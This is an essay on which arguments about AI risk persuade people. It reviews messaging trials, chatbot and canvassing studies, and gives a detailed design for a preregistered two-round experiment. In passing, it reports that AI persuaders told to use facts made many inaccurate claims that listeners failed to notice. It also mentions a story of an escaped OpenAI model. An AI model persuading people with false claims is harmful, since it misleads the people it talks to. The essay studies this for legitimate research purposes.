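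Country and date could also matter. In a 2026 Gallup poll cited by Waging Nonviolence, 71% of Americans opposed building an AI data centre in their area, while 53% opposed a nuclear power plant. An environmental argument might therefore be even more persuasive in the United States than in Britain, or less persuasive if most people who could be persuaded already agree.

The news can change which harms people are angry about within days. While the lab was collecting answers, there was a scandal over people using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to make fake nude images. Anger about children's safety surged in participants' written answers the week the scandal peaked, according to the forum post. The comparison is still fair because all groups in a randomized trial are exposed to the same news, but the same trial in a different month could have a different winner. YouGov's *Britons are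 increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed another week of public warnings.

Nobody has established why messages about extinction do so badly. Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, underestimate exponential growth, and can't see themselves in a story about everyone dying. These explanations are plausible, but a simpler one is that many people don't believe the warnings. A reader of the forum post wrote that extinction risk is "massively overblown" and that most people they knew thought so too.

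What an advocate should do depends on why people don't act. If they don't believe the argument, a clearer case or a real example could help, as the story of the escaped OpenAI model seemed to in Engagious' focus groups. If they believe it but feel powerless, a more convincing case might make things worse, and the advocate should instead spend the time on what the listener can do. Asking people how likely they think extinction is and whether they could do anything about it would help separate the two groups.

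### The dispute over leading with present harms

*Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* makes the fullest case for starting with harms people can already see. It argues that AI companies lobby against safety rules both while governments draft them and after they pass. Only an organized public can match that pressure, because politicians can't ignore an issue that decides elections, and people organize over water, jobs and children rather than extinction. Once rules exist, it says, governments can expand them to cover more serious dangers.

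The post's main example of such expansion is Britain's Online Safety Act. The Act grew out of the death of Molly Russell, a girl who had seen harmful content that Instagram's algorithm showed her. It became a broad system of duties for online platforms, which the government has since extended to AI chatbots. Rules against present harms and rules against catastrophe both need testing, incident reporting and independent oversight, so adopting one set could make the other easier to adopt. The post calls this overlap its "least proven claim".

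Some of the post's other evidence is weaker than it seems. The post compares PauseAI's largest protest at the time, which drew about 300 people in London in February 2026, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. But signing a petition usually takes much less time than attending a march. The residents also had one nearby project to stop, while the marchers wanted to change a global industry. The difference in numbers may have more to do with whether people expected to win than with how they respond to arguments about extinction.

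The post also cites a Seismic Foundation survey of more than 10,000 people in five countries. In it, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years, while campaigners talked more about extinction. Without a control group, we can't know whether the campaigners' messages sped up or slowed that decline.

Even if leading with present harms mobilizes more people, critics can still ask what those people will demand. In Uruguay, for example, campaigners went to court in 2022 and learned that a planned Google data centre would use 2 million gallons of drinking water a day, during a severe shortage. Google made the project smaller, dropped water cooling, and went ahead. This gave the campaigners much of what they wanted but did little for anyone who feared that AI systems would escape human control.

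Residents of the Dutch town of Zeewolde objected to a Meta data centre that would have used at least twice as much electricity as the town, and to the two years of secret negotiations behind it. The council approved the project in December 2021, but opponents then won a majority in the local elections, and Meta abandoned it by July 2022. The Netherlands has since limited its largest data centres to two sites. If enough countries set similar limits, AI development could slow down whatever the reason for the rules, but if only a few do, companies can build elsewhere.

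The argument depends on how much support for one cause carries over to the other. Suppose a leaflet about a data centre gets 70 people to write to their representative, and a leaflet about extinction gets 10, all of whom ask for limits on the most powerful AI systems. The first leaflet does more for those limits only if more than 10 of its 70 letter writers also ask for them. That is a small share, but a campaign about water could easily fall short of it, because people can support the campaign without having heard of such limits.

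The reader who thought extinction risk was overblown would join a movement against the harms that are "plainly visible right now", but not one concerned only with extinction, which they thought would backfire by feeding AI companies' marketing hype. A campaign that starts with present harms would gain this reader's support, but might lose it when it turns to superintelligence. Another reader asked them which harms they meant and what measures they wanted, which an advocate would also need to know. The first reader might well support independent safety standards, as most Americans do, but oppose a halt to the most advanced systems.

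Advocates can discuss both existential risk and immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign that reading about existential risk makes people care less about immediate harms. Engagious reports that its script, which covers immediate harms and then catastrophes, works with men and women of both ideologies. But no group heard the catastrophes first, so the order may not have helped.

The best argument may also depend on the audience. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* praises ControlAI for winning over British lawmakers with warnings about extinction, and objects only to using those warnings to build a mass movement. A legislator can propose a law alone, so doesn't need to feel that a protest would succeed. None of the trials of arguments about AI and the environment involved legislators, so an advocate meeting one can't assume that the argument that did best in those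 trials will also work best there.

An experiment could measure how much the support gained by talking about present harms carries over to limits on the most powerful AI systems. Researchers would randomly assign people to read about either present harms or extinction, then ask everyone to sign the same petition for those limits. If the present-harms group signed more often, critics would have much less reason to object to starting with harms such as water use and job losses. If it signed less often, despite being more willing to act in general, advocates who care mainly about catastrophe would have good reason to talk about catastrophe.

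## Experiments on persuasion by conversation

Most experiments on AI risk arguments gave people something to read or watch, while advocates mostly talk to people. A conversation may persuade better than a text because the advocate can answer objections. The advocate may also learn from it which arguments work. These are separate claims, because an advocate can change a listener's mind without finding out what changed it.

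### Conversation against a fixed message

The largest test is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, in which 76,977 British adults took part and AI models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Reading a 200-word message moved opinions by 6.1 or 6.9 points on a 100-point scale, depending on which model wrote it. A conversation moved them 2.9 or 3.6 points more than the message did. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o, one of the models, remained.

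The conversations lasted nine minutes on average, so they probably contained far more than 200 words. They may have been more persuasive because the AI said more, not because people could reply.

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, came closer to separating the two explanations. They had GPT-4 argue against the existing views of about 3,700 Americans, half of them on immigration and half on what teachers should say about politics in school. Chance decided whether a person saw a control or one of four treatments:

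- a single generic message
- a single message tailored to the person's traits and beliefs
- a six-turn argument
- a six-turn "motivational interview", which drew out the person's own reasons for changing their mind

Most of these treatments moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 points. The six-turn argument did no better than the generic message, although the experiments were large enough to detect a difference of about 2 points. The interview often did worst. Argyle and colleagues checked that the treatments made largely the same core arguments, which may be why conversation had no advantage.

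A good recording can also be as persuasive as a conversation. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) compared a chatbot with a three-minute video in which a teacher explained why he wanted undocumented immigrants to be eligible for cheaper college tuition. Both raised support for the policy by about 13 percentage points. After five weeks, each kept more than half of its original effect on a broader index of support. In a second experiment on three issues, the chatbot was no more persuasive than campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds.

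This comparison may slightly understate how persuasive conversation can be. Chen and colleagues chose the teacher's video because it had been very persuasive in earlier research. They also told the chatbot to listen, build rapport and show compassion, but this turned out not to be the most persuasive approach for chatbots.

### Facts, accuracy and tailoring

*The Levers of Political Persuasion* also randomly assigned the AI one of eight strategies. Telling it to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 points for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Two strategies, appealing to the listener's moral values and deep canvassing (drawing out the listener's views before offering arguments), did worse than that basic instruction. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more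 persuasion.

The extra claims were often wrong. When the researchers told a March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other strategies. The falsehoods themselves don't seem to have helped persuade people, since another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information.

Listeners can't be relied on to notice errors. In later experiments by some of the same researchers, the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with listeners' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. An advocate who cites every statistic that comes to mind may therefore get no sign from listeners that some are wrong. A legislator's staff can check the statistics afterwards, though, and the experiments didn't measure how that affects the advocate's reputation.

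Tailoring messages to the listener added little to their effect. Giving the AI personal information, such as the listener's initial opinion, age or party, raised its effect by 0.43 points, from a baseline of 8.5 points. Argyle and colleagues also found that their tailored message was no more persuasive than their generic one.

These results count against choosing a different argument for each type of person, but not against answering the question somebody has just asked, which a chatbot can do without knowing the person's background. Samin is mostly answering questions in this way when he supplies whatever information a listener turns out to lack.

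### Conversations at the door

The best evidence on face-to-face persuasion comes from canvassing. According to Scientific American, the Los Angeles LGBT Center developed deep canvassing after California voters banned same-sex marriage in 2008. A well-known study reported that the method worked extremely well, but the journal *Science* retracted the study in 2015.

David Broockman and Joshua Kalla then ran their own experiment in Miami. According to PBS's *Face-to-face canvassing reduces transgender prejudice, study says*, 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters, whom the researchers had randomly split into groups. In *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016), Broockman and Kalla report that a single conversation of about ten minutes markedly reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

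Activists worked out the method by talking to voters, and a randomized experiment later confirmed that it changed attitudes. This is a success for experienced judgement, but the experiment was still needed, because the activists' experience and an apparently fraudulent study would have been poor grounds for confidence.

Deep canvassing did badly when a chatbot was instructed to use it, but it may still work well when people use it. A canvasser at the door has a face, a voice and true stories from their own life, which an AI's typed messages lack.

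Experiments have given less support to canvassers' beliefs about who should do the talking. *Shared Demographic Characteristics Do Not Reliably Facilitate Persuasion in Interpersonal Conversations*, by Broockman, Kalla and colleagues, combined 6,139 observations from eight experiments. Six involved canvassing on transgender rights, immigration or abortion, and two involved video calls between Democrats and Republicans. The experiments paired people at random or very nearly at random.

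In a small survey, 80% of academics and campaign practitioners expected canvassers to be more persuasive with voters of their own race. In the canvassing experiments, the estimated gain from matching by race was 0.007 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.055. The conversations had an average effect of about 0.10 standard deviations, which would move support for a policy from 50% to about 54%. Matching by gender or age didn't meaningfully help either. Too few pairs matched on race, gender and age to rule out a benefit from matching on all three at once.

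Campaigns therefore have little to gain from matching volunteers and voters by age. All eight experiments took place in the United States, and none tested whether sharing a profession or party with the listener helps. García Martínez's impression that lawmakers with a background in computing respond differently concerns the listener's knowledge, not the listener's similarity to the speaker.

### What skill and practice add

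If conversations teach people what persuades, those who have had many of them should persuade much better than beginners. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) measured the difference in four experiments, which covered 18,978 typed conversations with 6,923 people who didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI. In the first three experiments, persuaders argued for positions on ten British policy issues. The effects below are on a 100-point scale, compared with a chat about something unrelated to politics.

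| Persuaders | Experience and preparation | Effect on opinions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | About 10,000 career conversations each, a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 |
| 87 tournament winners | About 13 practice conversations each, four days' notice | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | Nine years of competition on average, about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 |
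| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further eight hours of coaching | 9.7 |
| AI models | An instruction to use information | About 13 |

Skill and preparation matter, since the coached debaters had about twice the effect of ordinary people. But the canvassers, who had held thousands of conversations, were no more persuasive than amateurs who had held 13. The test was somewhat unfair to the canvassers, who worked for a fundraising firm and were used to speaking, not to typing about policy. In the fourth experiment, though, they raised money for Save the Children, a charity their firm had worked for from 2016 to 2023. They increased donations by 6.6 pence out of a possible £1, while the AI increased them by 21.3 pence.

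Hackenburg and colleagues started their tournament with 1,154 people and invited roughly the best tenth to the main experiment. These winners beat ordinary members of the public by 2.5 points, but this result is harder to interpret because they also had better pay, larger prizes, practice and time to prepare.

A rough calculation suggests that talent explains less than half of their lead. Pooling the groups, Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that the true effects of persuaders in the same group had a standard deviation of only about 0.7 points. If that also held among the people who entered the tournament, the best tenth, if selected perfectly, would be about $1.75 \times 0.7 \approx 1.2$ points above average. The actual selection could not have been perfect, because each person's score came from a limited number of conversations.

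In 71% of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, the listener's values or open questions than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the rest. By contrast, Northwestern University's *Who is persuasive* (2025) describes a study of ordinary people in which the best persuaders used personal stories, looked for common ground and saw the issue through the other person's eyes. Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison between stories and facts may partly reflect differences between the people who chose each.

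The AI's main advantage was probably that it could say more. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, it made 12 factual claims per conversation instead of about 37, and was just as persuasive as the coached debaters.

Advocates usually speak rather than type, so this result is less discouraging for them than it sounds. A coached debater typed around 280 words in a whole conversation, and the AI wrote about 1,900. Someone who speaks at 150 words a minute for half of a ten-minute meeting says 750. A typed experiment can't show whether listeners absorb spoken facts as well as written ones.

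### Coaching with measured results

In the first experiment, the debaters did not find out how persuasive they had been. The coaching then gave them feedback that advocates don't ordinarily get. They could reread their conversations and see how far each listener's opinion had moved and what the AI would have said at any point. They could also practise against the AI.

After coaching, the debaters wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Coaching may have done nothing, or it may have helped a fair amount. The debaters made only 1.6 more claims per conversation. At the earlier study's rate of 0.3 points per claim, these would add about half a point, which would probably not have been detected in this experiment. No group of debaters came back without coaching, so any improvement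 could have come from practice alone.

The feedback may have taught the debaters little because a single listener's change is such a noisy signal. Suppose a debater used two arguments in ten conversations each, and one argument was truly 2 points better. If listeners' changes had a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error of the difference would be

$$20\sqrt{\frac{2}{10}} \approx 8.9$$

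points, and the worse argument would look better about 41% of the time. That is for somebody who sees every listener's measured change. An advocate who sees only faces and replies has less to go on.

Even an accurate measurement on the day of a conversation would be little guide to how long its effect lasts. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again, five to ten months after their conversations about policy. Among those who replied, the effect of talking with a human had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, indistinguishable from zero, and the effect of talking with an AI had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9. The effects of deep canvassing lasted at least three months, so they don't always fade this fast, but an advocate who counts converts at the end of a meeting is probably including some who will return to their earlier views.

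### Whether persuaders can tell whom they persuaded

These experiments estimate average effects over many listeners. Researchers seldom ask persuaders to guess how much each listener's views changed, although that would be the most direct test of whether persuaders can judge this from a conversation. There appears to be no published study comparing such guesses with listeners' measured change, at least for political persuasion.

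Research on simpler judgements gives some reason for doubt. In *Speakers' overestimation of their effectiveness* (2002), people said ambiguous sentences while trying to convey a particular meaning, and they consistently overestimated how often the listener understood them. People who overheard the sentences and knew what the speaker meant did not make this mistake systematically. Speakers seem to have trouble hearing their own words without the meaning they have in mind.

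Boothby, Cooney and colleagues (2018) note in *The Liking Gap in Conversations* that people's guesses about how much a conversation partner likes them tend to be biased. This is partly because people are concentrating on what to say next and often miss signs that their partner likes them. An advocate who is thinking about the next argument could miss signs of doubt in the same way.

Neither study is about persuasion, and listeners may show agreement more clearly than liking. But the findings about overhearers suggest an easy precaution. A speaker could bring a colleague to the meeting and ask the colleague to give their impression first. This would be easier for García Martínez in a briefing for lawmakers than for a volunteer at a party.

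Persuaders may also appear to succeed often enough to feel confident. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, between 24% and 34% of listeners who initially opposed a position supported it after talking with a human, depending on the group of persuaders. Some of them would have switched anyway, because people rarely answer the same question identically twice. But a persuader who saw a quarter to a third of opponents switch would naturally credit the last argument made before each one did.

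### Getting people to talk at all

The participants in these experiments had agreed to take a paid survey. Hackenburg and colleagues paid theirs about £12 an hour, and the conversations typically lasted 10 to 14 minutes. Many people whom an advocate approaches on the street would not start a conversation, and most would not stay that long.

Chen and colleagues divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it. Most experiments measure only the second step, because everyone in them receives the message. Chen and colleagues estimate that persuading one voter with a chatbot would cost $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to use it, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they found that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand, since a campaign can always buy more advertisements.

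The figures from *The Levers of Political Persuasion* show how much this can matter. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people by about 9 points and a written message by 6.1. If 1,000 people would read the message, the conversation would need about 675 people to have the same total effect. An advocate who could get only 100 of them to talk would do far better by handing out the text, even though each conversation is more persuasive. (This assumes that people outside a survey would read the text properly, which is also optimistic.)

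There is some evidence that people enjoy these conversations once they start. Participants in that study could leave after two turns and still be paid, but they stayed for seven on average. Getting people to start is probably harder, and those who volunteer may be unusually easy to persuade, as the users of Samin's chatbot may be.

People outside a survey may also be more guarded. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, disclosing the intent to persuade reduced the chatbot's persuasive effect by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue. The researchers had chosen issues on which earlier chatbots had been persuasive. Somebody who stops to talk at a stall covered in PauseAI leaflets probably already knows that the people running it want to persuade them.

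Much of this does not apply to a legislator who has accepted a meeting. The advocate already has ten minutes of the legislator's attention, so they gain the extra effect of conversation without reaching fewer people, and they have time for more facts than a leaflet could hold. The legislator also knows why the advocate has come, and may have heard other people argue for something else that morning.

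## How to test AI risk arguments rigorously

Each experiment on AI risk arguments so far has been limited in some way. AI Impacts compared ten arguments but had only about 45 readers for each. Hoes and Gilardi had thousands of readers but tested only one kind of extinction message. Social Change Lab offered people a real petition but published only an index of how the arguments ranked. Advocates could address most of these limitations with a single study of about 10,000 people, and also use it to test their own intuitions about which arguments persuade people.

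### Ten arguments and fifty texts

The study starts with conversations, because they are the best way to find out what people misunderstand and what they object to. For a few weeks, the advocates write down every argument they use and every reply they get. A confused reader like Bostock's partner shows them what to rewrite. They list objections, like the parliamentarian's faith in company boards, for later. Suppose they end up with ten arguments that differ in substance and that every advocate believes.

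They then write five versions of each argument, because a worse argument can persuade more people than a good one if it is better written. Suppose the true effects of different versions of the same argument have a standard deviation of 1 point. If the study used one version of each, the measured gap between two equally good arguments would have a standard deviation of 1.4 points, even with a million readers. Using five versions of each would reduce that to about 0.6.

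In *Influences of study design on the effectiveness of consensus messaging*, Landrum, Davis and colleagues (2021) compared two ways of telling Americans that scientists think cannabis relieves chronic pain. One message said that 97% of medical scientists agree that it does, and the other said that there is substantial evidence that it does. Among people the researchers had not surveyed before, the 97% message raised estimates of how many scientists agree by about 12 points compared with a control message, but the evidence message did not raise them. A researcher who had tested only the evidence message might have concluded that telling people what scientists think is useless.

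Several people should write the texts, so that one person's style doesn't determine the result, and the texts should be about the same length. Each participant should read one text, picked at random.

Before anyone sees a result, every advocate privately writes down the effect they expect each text to have. They do this privately so that they don't copy the most senior colleague, and in writing so that they can't later misremember what they predicted.

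### A placebo for the control group

People in the control group read a placebo, a text of similar length about an unrelated topic. This way they spend as long on the survey as everyone else and answer the same questions, so neither the time nor the questions can explain a difference between the groups.

Landrum and colleagues asked 935 of their participants the same questions twice, a week apart, the second time after they had read a message. In all three groups, including the control group, people agreed less the second time that cannabis relieves pain. Without the control group, both messages being tested would have seemed to backfire. The researchers suspect that being asked twice made the issue seem more controversial.

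Their control message was not ideal either. It said that researchers were still investigating CBD, a compound in cannabis, and 87% of its readers took the main point to be that research on cannabis was continuing. A control text about AI and music, like the one AI Impacts used, could also affect what people think of AI. A text on an unrelated subject is safer. In one of the 36 experiments on policy messages reviewed in *Communicating the effectiveness and ineffectiveness of government policies* (Reynolds, Stautz and colleagues, 2020), the control group read about the planet Pluto.

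Even a placebo text about Pluto might put people in an unusual mood. Porter and Velez (2022), in *Placebo Selection in Survey Experiments*, found that researchers use placebos inconsistently. They recommend averaging over many placebos when nobody knows what side effects a single one has. The advocates could use twenty short texts, each on a different subject.

A placebo doesn't remove the demand effect, because only people who read about AI risk can guess that the researchers want them to worry about it. The survey should therefore ask about several issues besides AI and not reveal that advocates are funding the survey. The invitation shouldn't mention AI either, because people already interested in AI would then be more likely to take part, which can reverse the ranking of two arguments.

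### Beliefs, a law and a petition

The study needs at least three outcomes, since an argument can change one of them and leave the others alone:

- Belief: participants type in the chance, from 0 to 100%, that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe by a given year. (Typing avoids the extra changes that AI Impacts saw with sliders.)
- Policy support: they rate one specific law from 0 to 100, for instance a limit on the most powerful AI systems.
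- Action: they can sign a real petition for that law, and the researchers count the signatures.

Everyone gets the same law and the same petition, whichever text they read. If readers of a text about data centres could sign a petition about data centres, the study would be comparing petitions as well as arguments.

### How many people

An experiment needs enough people to tell a real difference from chance. Suppose two groups have $n$ people each and individual answers have a standard deviation of $\sigma$. The difference between the group averages then has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero, which happens by chance 5% of the time when there is no true difference.

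If the true difference were exactly 1.96 standard errors, the experiment would detect it only about half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall below the true value as above it. To detect it 80% of the time (80% power), the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. So the smallest difference $d$ that the study can reliably detect is

$$d = 2.80\sqrt{\frac{2\sigma^2}{n}}, \quad\text{which gives}\quad n = \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}.$$

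Halving the difference a study is meant to detect quadruples the number of people it needs, and so does doubling the standard deviation. In the study by Landrum and colleagues, answers on scales from 0 to 100 had standard deviations between about 18 and 36 points, depending on the question, so 25 is a reasonable guess.

Asking people the same question before they read anything reduces these numbers. If earlier and later answers correlate at $\rho$, the earlier answers account for a share $\rho^2$ of the variance in the later ones, leaving $\sigma^2(1-\rho^2)$. With a correlation of 0.8, that is 36% of the original variance.

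| True difference | People per group, asked only afterwards | People per group, asked before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 390 | 140 |
| 2.5 points | 1,570 | 570 |
| 1.3 points | 5,800 | 2,100 |

(A figure of about 750 readers per text would have been enough for AI Impacts to detect 1.3 points, because most of its participants repeated their earlier answer exactly. A new study can't count on that.)

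Researchers used to avoid asking people the same question twice because they feared people would stick to their earlier answer. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (*Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, 2021) compared asking once with asking twice in six studies and found that the results tended to be the same. Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (*Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, 2025) tested this with 13,163 Americans and found that asking twice did shrink the measured effects, by about 20% on average, but also cut the standard errors by about half.

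Asking beforehand is still worthwhile. If it shrinks a 1.3-point effect to 1.04 points, the study needs about 3,300 people per group instead of 2,100, but that is far fewer than the 5,800 needed without the earlier questions. The shrinkage also doesn't distort the ranking of arguments if it is about the same for each one. Researchers could skip the earlier questions for a randomly chosen fifth of participants to see whether the questions change how people respond to the texts.

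The advocates should plan for an effect of 1.3 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 25. Reynolds and colleagues found that telling people a policy works raises support for it by 0.11 standard deviations on average, equivalent to a rise from 50% to 54%. That would be about 2.75 points on this scale, but most of the studies they combined had a high risk of bias, and the effects of two good arguments probably differ less than those of an argument and a placebo.

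For the petition, the study has no earlier answer to adjust for. If a quarter of the placebo group signs, the study needs about 1,250 people per group to detect a rise to 30%.

### Why the winner will disappoint

When a test compares several arguments, the one with the best result is usually both good and lucky. Its result tends to overestimate how persuasive it is, because the luck is unlikely to repeat. This is called the winner's curse, and it also affects advocates who remember the most successful of their many conversations.

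Suppose the true effects of the ten arguments have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the estimate for each has a standard error of 2. Real differences then contribute a variance of 1 and noise a variance of 4, so only one fifth of the total is real. If true effects and errors both follow a normal distribution, the best guess is therefore to keep one fifth of any argument's lead over the average:

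$$\text{best guess} = \text{average} + \frac{1^2}{1^2+2^2}\times(\text{estimate} - \text{average}).$$

If the ten arguments average 1.5 points and the top one scores 5, its lead over the average shrinks from 3.5 points to 0.7, and the best guess of its true effect is 2.2 points. Statisticians call this adjustment shrinkage. It also applies to low scores, so an argument that scored −2 probably has a true effect of about 0.8.

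Shrinkage can go too far. If nine arguments are about equally good and the tenth is truly 6 points better, keeping only a fifth of its lead would hide a real discovery. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues at Meta, 2025) proposes adjusting the amount of shrinkage for each experiment, which makes the result less sensitive to wrong assumptions about the spread. With only ten arguments, any estimate of the spread will be rough, so advocates should try a few values and check whether their decision changes.

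Correcting the winner's score doesn't usually change which argument to use. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) separate the exaggeration in the winner's score from the loss that comes from picking the wrong winner, which they call regret. Say argument A scores 5 points but has a true effect of 2, while argument B has a true effect of 3. A's score is 3 points too high, but choosing A over B loses only 1 point of effect. In their simulations, choosing the highest scorer was the best way to keep regret low. Shrinkage also leaves the arguments' order unchanged if they all have the same number of readers. The correction matters when people need to know how much the argument will achieve, for example to decide whether a leaflet is worth printing.

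### What a noisy test is worth

A test with an error of 2 points can still help an advocate who has to pick an argument, even when the true effects differ by only about 1 point, because the alternative is to guess. But the test can't show that the argument that scores highest is better than the runner-up, and often it can't show that the argument works at all.

The table compares several ways of choosing among the ten arguments. It assumes that true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point and are jointly normal with the forecasts, ratings or test results. The same calculation as for the ten campaign advertisements then gives each method an average gain of 1.54 points times its correlation with the true effects.

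| How the advocate chooses | Correlation with true effects | Average gain over a random pick (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One person's forecast | 0.10 | 0.15 |
| Readers' ratings of how persuasive each text is | 0.25 | 0.4 |
| Average of 20 people's forecasts | 0.32 | 0.5 |
| Test with an error of 2 points | 0.45 | 0.7 |
| Test with an error of 1 point | 0.71 | 1.1 |
| Knowing the true effects | 1.00 | 1.5 |

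(The correlations for forecasts are illustrative, the one for ratings matches O'Keefe's 58%, and nobody has measured any of them for AI risk arguments.)

The noisy test gains more than four times as much as one person's forecast. If researchers survey people before and after they read an argument, getting the error down to 2 points takes about 56 readers per argument, or 560 in total. In its funding appeal on Manifund, Social Change Lab budgeted $13,175 to recruit participants in Britain and the United States, which is about $4 each if its figure of 1,600 people is for each country. At that price, the test would cost less than $2,500. Nobody should announce the winning argument as a scientific finding, but a campaign about to print 100,000 leaflets should run the test first.

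How much testing helps depends on how much the arguments' true effects differ. If those effects have a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, like those of presidential advertisements in 2020, choosing an argument with the noisy test gains less than a tenth of a point. Advocates would then do better to pick any clear and accurate argument and spend the money on reaching more people.

### Two rounds

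A study can use an adaptive design, in which the researchers look at the results as they come in and send more readers to the arguments that are doing well. In the most common version, Thompson sampling, an argument with a 30% chance of being the best gets 30% of the next batch of readers.

An adaptive design can greatly reduce the number of participants needed, or not reduce it at all. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* describes simulations with a control group and eight treatments. When one treatment succeeded 20% of the time and everything else 10%, the adaptive design needed 2,300 participants to find the best one. When the best treatment succeeded 12% of the time, it needed 23,810. Arguments about AI risk are probably closer to the second case.

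Adaptive designs also make effects harder to estimate. A trial that stops as soon as one treatment looks good enough will tend to stop when chance has inflated that treatment's result. In EGAP's easier simulation, the average estimated effect was 11.9 points when the true effect was 10. And an algorithm designed only to find the best result will assign few people to the control group, which researchers need to measure any effect.

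In *Adaptive Experimental Design*, Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green solve the last problem by keeping the control group about as large as the leading treatment. They also find that most of the gain in precision comes from using two batches instead of one. Researchers who don't want to run a complicated algorithm can test every argument in the first batch, then compare only the winner with the control group in the second.

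Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, combined these ideas to test ways of helping people recognize false posts on social media. Its *Helping Users to Assess Content Online* (2026) describes a trial with 6,000 people and 12 groups, including a control group. For four rounds, an algorithm assigned more people to the treatments that were performing better, but gave every group at least a 2% chance of receiving each new person. A fifth round randomly assigned 1,800 new people to either the leading treatment or the control group. That treatment was about 5.2 points ahead of the control group in the first four rounds and 4.9 points ahead in the fifth.

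Using new people in the last round protects against the winner's curse, because their answers didn't help choose the winner. But the winner may not be the best treatment. After four rounds, the algorithm gave it slightly less than a 50% chance of being the best, and the runner-up's average score was only 0.1 points lower. For most purposes, choosing the wrong one of two treatments that close makes almost no difference.

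The study of AI risk arguments could work like this:

| | First round | Second round (new people) |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | All ten, in five versions each | The best two, in the same five versions |
| Readers per argument | 300 | 2,100 |
| Placebo readers | 900 | 2,100 |
| Total | 3,900 | 6,300 |

The placebo group is larger in the first round because the researchers compare all ten arguments with it. Two arguments advance to the next round because the one that scores higher in the first may not be the better one. Recruiting the 10,200 participants at about $4 each would cost around $42,000.

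### Objections, and a month's delay

In the second round, people are also randomly assigned to read or not read the best objections from the advocates' list after their main text, because AI Impacts' first poll suggests that short counterarguments can turn a gain into a loss. Half of the placebo group reads the objections too, because the objections alone could reduce worry about AI.

This splits each group into halves of 1,050 people. The study could then detect an effect of about 1.8 points among people who read no objections. It could detect that objections weaken the effect only if they reduced it by about 2.6 points or more. A difference between two effects is harder to measure than a single effect because it includes noise from four groups instead of two.

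A month later, the researchers survey everyone again, because persuasive effects fade and may not all fade equally fast. If 40% of an effect remains, the researchers need about six times as many people to detect it as they needed to detect the full effect. Even if everyone came back and their answers a month apart correlated at 0.8, the second survey could detect only effects that were initially larger than about 3 points.

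Some participants won't come back after a month. Landrum and colleagues got 935 of 956 people to return, which is excellent, but they waited only a week. The researchers should check whether the same share of each group returns. If an argument worries some readers so much that they don't come back, the results will understate its effect.

### Deciding in advance what counts

Testing ten arguments against a placebo creates ten chances of a false positive. If none of the arguments worked and the ten comparisons were independent, at least one would still be statistically significant about 40% of the time. Measuring three outcomes raises the number of chances to thirty, and reporting separate results for men, women, liberals and conservatives raises it to well over a hundred.

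The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. With ten comparisons, the threshold becomes 0.5% and the 15.7 in the sample size formula rises to 26.6, so the study needs about 70% more people. Ofcom used a less strict correction (Benjamini-Hochberg), which limits the expected share of false successes among the significant results. The two-round study largely avoids the problem because its second round compares only two arguments with the placebo.

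Corrections only help if readers know how many comparisons the researchers made. The advocates should therefore preregister the study by publishing the following before it starts:

- all the texts, placebos and questions
- which outcome is the main one
- the rule for choosing the two arguments that go through to the second round
- when data collection stops
- which participants they will exclude, and why
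- their own forecasts, perhaps sealed until the results are in

Advocates need preregistration more than most researchers do because they have favourite arguments. Someone who hopes that "second species" will win can easily find a good reason to exclude the readers who didn't like it. If researchers exclude people who misunderstood the text, they will lose more readers of a confusing argument than of the placebo, and the groups will no longer differ only by chance. Attention checks should therefore come before the text.

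### Testing the advocates

Comparing the forecasts with the results shows how well the advocates' intuition works. The forecasts can be scored on three things, and an advocate can be good at one and bad at the others.

The advocate's ranking of the arguments matters most. Researchers can score it by pairwise accuracy, which is how often the advocate picks the argument that does better in the test. In the first round, each argument's estimated effect would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. If the true effects have a standard deviation of 1 point, this noise means that even someone who knew them exactly would agree with the test on only 77% of pairs, so an advocate who gets 65% right is doing well.

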